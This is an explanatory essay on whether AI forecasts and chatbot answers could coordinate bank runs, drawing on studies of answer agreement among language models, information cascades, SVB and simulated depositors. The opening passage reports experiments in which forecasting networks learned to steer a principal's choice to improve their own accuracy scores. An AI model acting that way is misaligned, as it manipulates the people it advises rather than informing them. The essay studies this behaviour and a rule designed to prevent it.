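Hudson proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the principal picks the action they would choose if they knew the truth. Among rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The rule guarantees strict incentives for honesty only about the chosen action, although some extensions guarantee more.

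In Hudson's experiments, neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated principal. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the choice. Their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate, and the principal's results stopped improving. Networks trained under the joint rule avoided both problems. The rule also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and one version did so faster than training that only removed the incentive. The experiments used small artificial tasks, and Hudson recommends tests with real data.

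The rule suits a central bank deciding whether to guarantee a bank's deposits. It could privately ask two AI systems how likely the bank is to fail with a guarantee and without one. The depositors' problem is different because 100 people each make their own choice. They could learn from a conditional forecast that the chance of failure is 10% if everyone stays and 99% if everyone leaves, but they would still have to guess which will happen.

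Competition could even make a run more likely if the forecasters announced a chance of failure to the public. Suppose two AI systems both announce 10%, and depositors act on the average. If one switches to 99%, the average rises to 54.5% and all the depositors withdraw their money. The system that switched has an error of 0.0099, and its rival 0.80. Subtracting the rival's score no longer cancels the gain from steering, because the two made different forecasts and the run made one far more accurate than the other. Hudson's proof avoids this problem by having the forecasters make a separate prediction for each action.

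### People who think an AI has predicted them

In all these examples, people take the forecast seriously. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how far people adjust their behaviour to an AI they believe can predict it. They ran four online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

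In the main task, participants could take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already final, and participants did not know it. Taking both boxes therefore paid $1 more, whatever Box B held. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect $3 from taking only Box B and $1 from taking both.

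In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided what was in the box. In the second study, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15.3% with a random process. Chatting with an AI system beforehand made no significant difference. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B, and so giving up the certain dollar, by 3.39.

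The participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, and no AI was actually making predictions. In the second study, those in the AI conditions guessed that it was right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box did not rate it significantly more accurate than those who took both. So belief in the AI's accuracy was not enough to explain the choice. Naito and Shirado think that people also differ in whether they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has already predicted.

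Predictions from human experts also influenced people's choices. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made a prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

The fourth study repeated the box task five times and showed participants the prediction after each round. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. All the improvement came from participants for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. They found Box B empty every time, so they had good reason to start taking the dollar, and this may explain much of the rise more simply. Even so, 30.6% of these participants took only Box B in the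 last round.

This is fairly strong evidence that many people will give up a small certain gain because they think an AI has predicted their choice, but much weaker evidence about crowds. Each participant decided alone, for a payoff that did not depend on other participants, and nobody saw a forecast before choosing. Following a public warning about a bank is different because it may be sensible even for a depositor who thinks the AI knows nothing, if she expects other depositors to follow it. Naito and Shirado asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was, but not how they thought other people would respond to it.

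## Whether chatbot answers become common knowledge

In the bank example, all 100 depositors read the same warning and know that the others are reading it. But when Anna asks a chatbot whether her bank is safe, it usually writes a reply for her alone. Another depositor may get different advice, because replies are partly random and may depend on a user's earlier conversations.

Whether chatbot answers can coordinate people depends on whether users get the same answer, know that others get it, and expect others to act on it. *Correlated answers* are answers that tend to agree across users or models, whether or not the users know it. They work like a broadcast answer only if users know that others are getting them too.

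Anna doesn't have to see anyone else's reply to realise this. Suppose she knows that a popular chatbot warns either 90% or 10% of the people who ask about her bank, and she considers the two equally likely. She asks and gets a warning, so there is now a 90% chance that it is warning most people. If she thinks that all the other depositors have asked too, and that 90% of those who get a warning will act on it, she sees about a 90% chance that the bank will fail, so she should withdraw her money.

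If she thinks that only half of the others have asked, she expects at most about 40 of them to leave, which the bank would survive, so she stays. She also stays if she sees the reply as advice written just for her and never wonders what the chatbot is telling other people.

### How often the answers agree

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often two independent answers match. They gave 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a colour, to 301 people and 16 language models. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for differing from it. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions.

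The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller DeepSeek models. The table shows the chance that two answers matched.

| Pair | No incentive | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| A model and a copy of itself | 58% | 72% | 27% |
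| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The condition without an incentive is the most like an ordinary chatbot query, and even there the models agreed much more often than people did. Asked for a car manufacturer, the models said Toyota 92% of the time, while the most common answer among people was Ford, at 29%. Answers from different companies' chatbots agree less often, but still much more often than people's answers do.

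The models gave more obvious answers when they had a reason to match. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when they could name any positive number, and 79% when they had to match. Telling them their partner was an exact copy, or a person, made little difference on average. If depositors let AI agents move their money, the agents might therefore converge on one action even though the depositors know nothing about one another.

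The models were much worse than people at choosing different answers from one another, as the drivers deciding between a highway and a back road needed to do. They could produce enough alternatives, since two copies of a model agreed only 12% of the time when each first listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random.

Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. This roughly imitates a chatbot that adapts to its user. The models' answers became more like people's, but the main differences remained. Reducing the randomness of the models' word selection made them agree more.

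These percentages don't measure how often two depositors would get the same advice. The questions had many possible answers, whereas two replies to a yes-or-no question would agree at least half the time by chance. Every copy of a model also got the same wording, while real users ask in their own words and get several paragraphs back. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

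A small test of newer models, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, suggests that agreement depends heavily on the question. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. But across all the prompts, two models gave exactly the same answer only about 43% of the time, and less often on open-ended prompts.

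### Where models and people notice different things

A depositor has to predict what other people will do, so it also matters whether the options that stand out to a chatbot stand out to people too. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison used Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70B), Qwen 2 and 2.5 (72B), and GPT-oss 20B and 120B. They also tested smaller Llama and Qwen models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

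The models in the main comparison agreed with each other more than people did when simply asked to pick an option. When the task was to match a partner, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from a single family agreed more than models from a mixture of families.

Some of the failures involved cultural knowledge. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from a list that also included Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, while the models split between two options. Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham led almost all of them to choose Saturday night. The same instruction didn't help with a list of places from which most people chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever place came first.

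From a list of years, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss 120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

The effect of option order also makes it less likely that users get the same answer. If a chatbot's advice depends on whether Anna asks "Should I stay or withdraw?" or "Should I withdraw or stay?", two depositors with the same worry could get opposite answers. However, Aharon and colleagues studied games with no correct option, and the answers of a model with real evidence about a bank should depend less on the order of the options.

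### Shared forecasting errors

Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. For each question, Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast to get the model's error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

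Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise, and contrasts their error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. But some of that correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. Three forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, although none of them would be biased. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

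Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts later moved slightly towards the models' forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

This is weak evidence that there was no influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and were far more accurate than the models. The second set of forecasts began in February 2023, so some forecasters may have had only a few months to use ChatGPT and could not have consulted the newer models in the study.

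Before ChatGPT existed, the crowd already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro's explanation that the models learned human biases from their training data is plausible, though five topics are too few to be sure of much. If he is right, a nervous public and a chatbot could both overestimate the risk to a bank without either influencing the other. If people then did what the chatbot advised, that would not show that they had followed its advice.

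### Who asks, and what others think they do

In February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, according to a survey of 5,119 people in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About nine in ten had heard of chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure.

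Far fewer people get news from chatbots. In the same survey, 13% said they did. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) reports that 10% of people across many countries had done so in the previous week.

These numbers limit how many withdrawals chatbots could cause at the 100-depositor bank. Suppose half of the depositors use chatbots and the rest stay whatever happens. Even if every user asked about the bank, received a warning and withdrew their money, only about 50 people would leave, well short of the 70 needed for the bank to fail. If the share were 60%, the figure for people who read search summaries, the chance of reaching 70 would be about 2%. A bank that fails at 50 withdrawals would be in danger in both cases. The stronger bank would also be in danger if its customers were unusually heavy users of AI, or if the first withdrawals frightened people who had never seen the warning.

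Anna's choice depends on how many people she thinks have asked, and people don't always guess this well. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an elite college overestimated how many of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, guessing 65.2% on average. By contrast, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that Americans underestimated how many people use chatbots to write messages. Their average guess was 42.4%, and they thought their own friends, relatives and colleagues were less likely to do it than the general population.

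The difference may come from how visible the use is. KQED, reporting on research into students' AI use, describes one explanation for their high guesses about others' use, which is that they see AI tools open on laptops and hear people talking about ChatGPT. A chatbot message on a phone gives its recipient no such clue, and neither does a private question about a bank. The other explanation for the high guesses is that students under-report their own use, in which case their guesses about others may be less exaggerated than they appear.

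People also seem to estimate others' AI use partly from their own. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, those who used chatbots more for writing messages thought more of the population did so too. At the college, groups of students who used AI more gave higher estimates of their peers' use. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) gives a likely reason: people with no direct information start from their own behaviour. The depositors who have asked a chatbot about the bank may therefore be the most likely to overestimate how many others have asked.

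People may know that others use a chatbot without knowing what it tells them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, come closer to measuring whether people know what a chatbot says. They asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, says "true" when people ask it to check a claim. The median answer was between 45% and 54%, and the actual rate was 51.4% among posts on which Grok had given a clear verdict. The median answer was accurate, but someone with no idea might also guess about half. People also can't infer from the overall rate what Grok has said about a particular claim.

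### How private answers become public

AI summaries on search pages are probably the most widely read answers that resemble a broadcast. People who type the same words into the same search engine may well see similar summaries in the same prominent place. But the page looks the same to Anna whether she is the only person searching or one of 10,000. If her bank is on the evening news, she can guess from the coverage that other customers are searching too, and from the summary what answer they are reading.

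On X, anyone can tag Grok in a conversation and get a reply that others can see. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests made between February and September 2025 for Grok or a rival bot, Perplexity, to check a post.

Most of these replies are public, but few people see them. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests from the spring of 2025 and Grok's replies. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or responses. Nearly 80% of the requests were inside existing conversations, where casual readers are less likely to notice the reply. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public one. Their data come from the first three months after X introduced the feature, and the median doesn't describe the few replies that spread widely, the ones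 that could affect a bank.

X also has Community Notes, which are much closer to a broadcast. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and if enough contributors with different views rate a note as helpful, it appears directly beneath the post. Everyone who reads the note can assume that others looking at the post see it too. But notes are slower and rarer than Grok's answers. In Bobek and colleagues' data, Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request, while the first helpful note typically came 21 hours after the original post. Among 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026, Wack and Warren found about 30 answers from Grok for every post with a visible note.

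Public replies to the same question can also contradict one another. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of an airport. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that different replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. A reader who saw only one reply might have assumed that everyone else had seen the same answer.

Screenshots remove this variation by turning one reply into a fixed text. The Quint describes an Indian user who defended a post about education statistics with a screenshot in which Grok appeared to confirm her claim. Her readers all saw the same answer and could see that it was part of a public argument. They could not see what Grok had told other people, and a user who gets ten replies can post the one she likes best. In this case, another user responded by asking Perplexity for a second opinion.

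News reports reach more people, but they can change how people interpret an answer. The Al-Monitor article reported Grok's answer and said it was wrong, citing DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). A similar article about Anna's bank would make the warning widely known but also give depositors a reason to expect one another to ignore it. That might calm them, unless they thought many people had read only the headline.

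Counts of requests can also make private interest visible. The news site Indicator runs a dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests for fact-checks from Grok, with the number of requests and the median reply for each. A similar page for banks would show Anna how many people were asking about her bank and what they were being told. Publishing both could make thousands of correlated answers work almost like a broadcast.

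### Whether readers expect others to act

There is less evidence about whether people expect others to follow a chatbot's advice. Surveys of chatbot use are a poor guide because people can read an answer without trusting it. Gottfried and colleagues found that most Americans who don't use chatbots cite possible inaccuracy as a reason. If Anna knows this, she should not expect depositors who share this concern to withdraw their money because of a screenshot.

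Trust may also divide along political lines. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check posts were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. A warning from one bot might therefore seem decisive to some depositors and irrelevant to others. If the two bots disagreed, neither answer would be an obvious focal point for all the bank's depositors.

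Measured accuracy does little to help depositors here. Wack and Warren report that in Renault and colleagues' study, Grok's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with those of a professional fact-checker about as often (57.9% of the time) as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). But few depositors will know this, and each would also have to think that the others knew it.

AI agents that act for their owners would remove much of this uncertainty. If Anna knew that most other depositors had authorised the same agent to move their savings when it judged a bank unsafe, she would no longer have to wonder whether they would read or believe its warning. She would only need to predict what the agent would do, and her own copy's answer would be good evidence of that.

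### When a crowd may be repeating one answer

People can also learn what a chatbot has said by watching what its users do. But when many people do the same thing, it can be hard to tell whether they reached their conclusions separately or all asked the same AI system.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an *information cascade* as a situation in which someone who observes others makes the same choice regardless of their own information. Suppose financial analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a stock, and each has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier recommendations but not the evidence behind them. Good and bad stocks are equally common, and an undecided analyst follows her own evidence.

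If the first two analysts recommend buying, the chance that the stock is good is about 84%. A third analyst with negative evidence should still put the chance at 70%, so she recommends buying too. Others therefore can't infer her evidence from her recommendation, and everyone after her is in the same position. The crowd is wrong about 16% of the time, however many analysts join it.

Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, adds a shared AI signal to this model. Analysts who use AI all see the same signal, and the others have independent evidence. Nobody can tell who uses AI. If the third analyst knew that the first two had both relied on an AI system with 70% accuracy, she would count their choices as one piece of evidence. The chance that the stock was good would then be only 70%, and her own negative evidence would lower it to 50%. If she knew only that each of the two was equally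 likely to have used AI or independent evidence, the chance would be about 79% before she considered her own evidence.

Shared AI use therefore has two opposing effects. It makes a run of identical choices more likely, which Wang calls *echo-herding*. It also gives observers a reason to give such a run less weight, which he calls the *echo-discount*. Which effect is stronger depends on how accurate the AI is.

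If the AI is less accurate than an individual's own evidence, its users tend to join the crowd before anyone can work out what it told them. When more than half of people use it, the crowd is wrong more often than without AI. When only a few people use it, the crowd can be right more often, because observers discount the early choices and rely on their own evidence for longer. This improvement depends on what undecided people do.

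But if the AI in this example is right more than about 84% of the time, its users trust it enough to go against the crowd, however long everyone else has been making the same choice. When one of them does, observers can infer the AI's answer, and from then on they all follow it. The crowd is then wrong exactly as often as the AI, so an AI with 90% accuracy produces a crowd that is wrong 10% of the time. The number of AI users affects only how quickly this happens.

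Between these two levels, improving the AI can make the crowd more likely to be wrong. In Wang's example, 10% of people use AI and the others' evidence is right 70% of the time. As the AI improves, the chance that the crowd is wrong generally falls, but at two points it jumps by about 3 or 4 percentage points. The AI's accuracy then has to rise by another 4 or 5 points to bring that chance back down to where it was before the jump.

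Wang's results are theoretical. Wang assumes that everyone knows how accurate the AI is and how many people use it, and that all its users see exactly the same signal. Ballestero and colleagues found less agreement than that, even between copies of one model.

The model also leaves out what makes bank runs dangerous, which is that each depositor's outcome depends on what the others do. Wang's analysts only want to be right about the stock, and their pay doesn't depend on what the others choose. If Anna sees 40 people withdrawing their money and suspects that they all asked the same chatbot, she should discount the withdrawals as evidence that the bank is weak. But they bring the bank just as close to failure as 40 independent decisions would. Her suspicion may even give her a reason to withdraw her own money, because other depositors who use that chatbot have probably received the same warning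 and may be about to withdraw theirs.

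## Runs on banks and funds

Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model explains where depositors' losses come from, which the example of the 100-depositor bank leaves out. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) uses a simplified version of the model. To illustrate, suppose ten people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank's investments double in value if it can leave them alone, and it promises 1.25 to anyone who withdraws early. If everyone waits, each person gets 2. If eight withdraw early, the bank pays them the entire 10 it holds and has nothing left for the other two. If all ten withdraw early, they get 1 each.

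People who withdraw early take out more than they put in, at the expense of those who wait. Waiting pays better only if fewer than six people withdraw early. It is again an equilibrium for everyone to wait and also for everyone to withdraw early, even though the bank's investments are sound. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that a sunspot might determine which equilibrium occurs, but they did not model this.

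Economists disagree about how many real runs happen this way. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the banking crises of the Great Depression were not due to a worsening economy, while later researchers put more weight on weak banks. Arifovic and Jiang describe a 2003 study in which Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason tried to use banks' finances and economic conditions to explain which banks failed. These factors explained the failures well in three crises in 1930 and 1931, but left much of the rise in failures in early 1933 unexplained. The rest might be due to panic or to weaknesses that the data did not capture.

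### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had real weaknesses in March 2023. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of its long-term investments, and many of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. Its customers were mainly technology start-ups, which had close ties through their venture capital investors and often talked to one another on Twitter. On March 9, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, as Sandri, Grigoli and colleagues recount in *Keep calm and bank on* (2023). The bank failed the next day.

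Alarm about Silicon Valley Bank spread from investors to the wider public. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, report that tweets with the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, rose sharply at about 9 a.m. on March 9. Tweets that called the bank "SVB" or "Silicon Valley Bank" followed about two and a half hours later.

It is hard to tell whether Twitter made the crisis worse, because people also tweet about banks that are already in trouble. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) therefore compared American banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run. They used the fall in a bank's share price to measure how badly the crisis hit it, because they did not have hourly or daily deposit figures.

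In Cookson and colleagues' 2023 draft, the third of banks with the most Twitter discussion lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value in the first half of March 2023 than other banks. In the 2025 revision, the extra loss for banks with high Twitter exposure is 4.3 points. Twitter mattered most at vulnerable banks, which had many uninsured deposits and large losses on their investments. According to the draft, the most discussed of these banks lost about 30% of their value, compared with 15% for those with little Twitter activity. Vulnerable banks with high Twitter exposure also lost more uninsured deposits over the quarter.

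This is fairly good evidence that Twitter amplified the crisis, although banks with talkative customers may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. How Twitter did so is less clear. A depositor can learn from a tweet that her bank has lost money, that other depositors are leaving, or both, and Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of news could make a run worse.

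Some of the results suggest that news about other depositors mattered. The share price losses associated with earlier Twitter exposure were mostly at banks where people talked about withdrawing money during the crisis. In the revised version, attention on Twitter predicted losses over the following hours, especially when people retweeted the messages widely, but a negative tone did not amplify the risks. A retweet adds no facts about the bank, but it shows that more people are paying attention. It also brings the original news to people who had missed it, so the information effect could explain this result too.

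### Simulated depositors and large depositors

A simulation can keep the bank's condition the same while changing how people communicate. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, a language model plays depositors who differ in how much risk they accept and how much attention they pay to other people. Each depositor decides whether to stay or withdraw and can write a post for others to read. The network connecting the depositors is based on Twitter activity in March 2023.

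In the model, adding connections within a bank made runs more likely and faster, although the bank was no weaker. Failures at other banks were rare until the rate at which alarm spread between banks reached about 0.10, then increased sharply.

In this simulation, communication alone can turn a manageable problem into a run. Simulated depositors can write about the bank's finances as well as about people leaving, so the results do not show which kind of information led to the run. The researchers checked the language model against laboratory experiments with people but present the study as a proof of concept rather than a forecast.

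They also criticise the idea that a random public event selects one of several equilibria, because bank supervisors cannot measure such an event or test a bank against it in advance. They would rather measure how closely depositors are connected. This is a reasonable point about supervision, but it doesn't make the random-event explanation wrong. A close network may be dangerous because its members can expect one another to have seen the same message.

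Who reads a warning may also matter more than how many people read it. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* cites a 2024 study by Marco Cipriani and colleagues, who used payments data to identify 22 banks with run-like outflows in March 2023. A few large depositors drove these runs. A warning that reached only those depositors could have done more damage than one that reached thousands of people with small, insured accounts.

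### Random forecasts in the laboratory

Arifovic and Jiang removed news about the bank. In each of their 18 sessions, ten people played a version of the Diamond and Dybvig game for 50 rounds. Before every round, all ten saw the same forecast of either many or few withdrawals. A computer had generated the forecasts at random. Players read this in the instructions, along with a statement that the experimenter knew no more than they did about how many people would withdraw.

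Waiting was the better choice only if enough of the ten people waited, and the researchers varied how many were needed. When more than two needed to wait, almost nobody withdrew, whatever the forecast. When all ten needed to wait, more than eight withdrew on average after either forecast. But when more than seven needed to wait, 5.09 more people withdrew on average after a forecast of many withdrawals than after a forecast of few.

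In four of the six sessions with this intermediate requirement, the group followed the forecasts to the end. The bank there never ran out of money after a forecast of few withdrawals, but did so in 71% to 86% of the rounds with a forecast of many. In the other two sessions, players followed the forecasts at first, but gradually stopped trusting them after some forecasts of few withdrawals failed to reduce withdrawals enough. Both groups ended up withdrawing almost every time. *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (2019), the published version of the study, also reports strong responses only where players were most uncertain about one another.

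The experimenters had given the forecasts a reputation for accuracy by fixing the number of withdrawals in six practice rounds so that every forecast came true. An AI system would have to earn a similar reputation from its forecasts of real events or from its success at other tasks.

By this measure, the 100-depositor bank looks fairly safe from a baseless warning. It survives if 31 people stay, and in an earlier experiment by Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, groups remained calm when half or fewer of their members had to wait. A bank that failed at 30 or 40 withdrawals would be in the range where groups were unpredictable and a forecast could have a large effect. The comparison is rough because a depositor who stays too long at the 100-depositor bank suffers an outright loss, unlike the players in the experiment.

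Arifovic and Jiang conclude that officials should word their statements with particular care in a crisis. They mention the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the Federal Reserve announced that its payment system was "fully operational". Observers credited the message with helping to keep the public confident.

### Which messages alarm and which reassure

Sandri and colleagues tested real messages on 6,327 Americans with bank accounts, starting in late April 2023, a few weeks after SVB failed. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how likely they were to withdraw deposits over the next year because they feared their bank might fail. About 2,000 people then saw no news, while four groups of about 1,000 each saw one message. Everyone then answered the question again.

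| Message | Change in readiness to withdraw | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SVB failed after a sudden run | Up by 0.17 points | People expected to lose more if their own bank failed, and better-educated people also thought failure more likely |
| The government insures deposits up to $250,000 | Down, by about enough to cancel the effect of the SVB news | People expected to lose less if their bank failed |
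| The Federal Reserve says that banks are "sound and resilient" | Down, by about enough to cancel the effect of the SVB news | People thought their bank less likely to fail |
| President Biden says that people can have confidence in the banks | Down among Democrats only | Trust depended on party |

A rise of 0.17 points is small compared with the average answer of 4.7 before the messages. From other answers, the researchers estimate that people who learned of SVB's failure would move 2% to 3% of their deposits out of their main bank. Only about a third of Americans had heard of SVB, so total deposits should have fallen by about 0.8%. *Panic-Driven Bank Runs and Public Communication* (2023), the researchers' summary for the website ProMarket, notes that they fell by 0.7% in the week of the run. This match makes the survey more convincing than most studies of what people say they would do.

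People who had used their bank for less than ten years reacted much more strongly to the SVB news than long-standing customers, and customers of national banks reacted more than those of state and local ones. The people most alarmed by the news were not necessarily the ones calmed by the reassurances. A run might therefore start among a minority of nervous depositors even if official statements calmed depositors on average.

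Sandri and colleagues see the response to the SVB news as evidence of panic, because the message said nothing about the participants' own banks. But a depositor could reasonably take one bank's collapse as a sign that others had similar losses, so the result doesn't rule out an information effect. Participants read the messages on their own screens, and nothing suggested that others were reading them at the same time. The experiment therefore measures how news affects individual depositors before they react to one another.

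The result for President Biden's message shows how a divided public can weaken a reassurance. In the earlier example of a bank troubled by rumours, a reassurance had to persuade only one in ten of the likely leavers. If only half of them trust the speaker, it has to persuade one in five of that half. Even if Anna trusts the speaker completely, she has to consider that other depositors may not.

### Rumours made with AI

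The best-known study of AI and bank runs examined rumours generated by AI. Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published the study in February 2025. They used generative AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that people's money was not safe in their bank, and showed examples to 500 people in the UK.

Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% of respondents then said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2% "somewhat likely". About 80% said they were likely to share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025). The companies estimated that £10 of targeted advertising could lead people to withdraw up to £1 million.

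These figures probably overstate the danger considerably. They show what people said after seeing the material, and some would have said the same without it. In Sandri and colleagues' survey, the average participant was already near the middle of the scale before reading any message, although more than 80% considered their deposits safe. The advertising estimate also assumes that people would do what they said, but they might check with their bank first or forget.

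The high share of people willing to pass the material on may matter more for coordination than the number who said they would move their money. Someone who sees a false story in an advert has little idea who else has seen it. If three friends then send it to her, she knows it is spreading.

The study is also about fabricated stories, not chatbot answers. Readers of a fake news site don't know that an AI system wrote it, so their trust in AI doesn't affect whether they believe it. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) notes that the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, gave a similar warning the previous November. That warning was also about people who deliberately use AI to spread disinformation.

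No AI-driven bank run had happened by February 2025, according to *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, which therefore lists the runs the British study warns about as a possible future harm. An AI system wrote that assessment, so it is weak evidence by itself. But none of the real runs described here began with a chatbot's answer, and what is known about AI systems in runs comes from models and simulations.

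### Thirty copies of one model

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, that investors in a fund don't always act together even when they all ask the same AI system what to do. The researchers simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could either redeem their share for 1 or stay. A separate copy of the language model DeepSeek-R1 decided for each of the 30, and all the copies received identical instructions.

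The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so redemptions reduce what is left for investors who stay. The payoff for staying also depends on the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1 given in the instructions. At a strength of 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else redeems, 0.98 if 15 others do and 0.72 if all 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria at any strength between 0.5 and about 0.77.

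All 30 copies redeemed when the fund was weak enough and stayed when it was strong enough. In between, some redeemed and others stayed. They almost always calculated correctly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake, but they disagreed about what the other investors would do. Some stayed because they expected the others to choose the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a rush to safety, thought the other investors were equally likely to stay or redeem, or prepared for the worst.

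The researchers had set the randomness of the model's answers to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs remained. These were enough to make the copies reason differently, because the copies lacked a focal point, with nothing in their instructions about what to expect of the other investors.

The researchers then hid the fund's strength and gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate. The copies now had different evidence, but the change made their expectations more alike. They all assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates were below some cutoff, and their choices switched close to the cutoff that the theory of global games predicts, about 0.57 here. In one round at a strength of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time they chose differently because their estimates differed.

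Depositors who use the same model therefore won't necessarily form the same expectation. If 100 depositors asked the same chatbot, in the same words, whether the others were about to run, they might get contradictory answers. At a bank that fails at 70 withdrawals, this disagreement could prevent a run. It would be less helpful in a panic, when the bank needs most depositors to stay.

The experiment used a single model from 2025, which was not told that the other investors were copies of it. Its instructions also included no recommendation or forecast of what the others would do, so the copies were more like people asking private questions than readers of a broadcast answer. A widely reported warning might provide the focal point that such systems lacked in this experiment.

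Anand and colleagues also tested simple programs that learn by trial and error, a method already common in automated trading. These coordinated much better than the language model. They all redeemed when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. But when the researchers added a chance that the fund would lose everything, the programs learned to redeem even from strong funds, where staying was better on average whatever the others did. A program that had lost money by staying tried it less often, so it had few chances to learn that staying was the better choice. The added risk made almost no difference to the language model, which calculated the average payoff instead of learning from losses.

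### A chatbot's answer and a viral post

A viral post can frighten people who were not thinking about their bank. A chatbot usually answers someone who is already worried, so its warnings are more likely to speed up a run than to start one. At SVB, the wider conversation began more than two hours after the first burst of investor tweets. A chatbot that searches the web could have relayed what the investors were saying to any depositor who asked about the bank during those hours.

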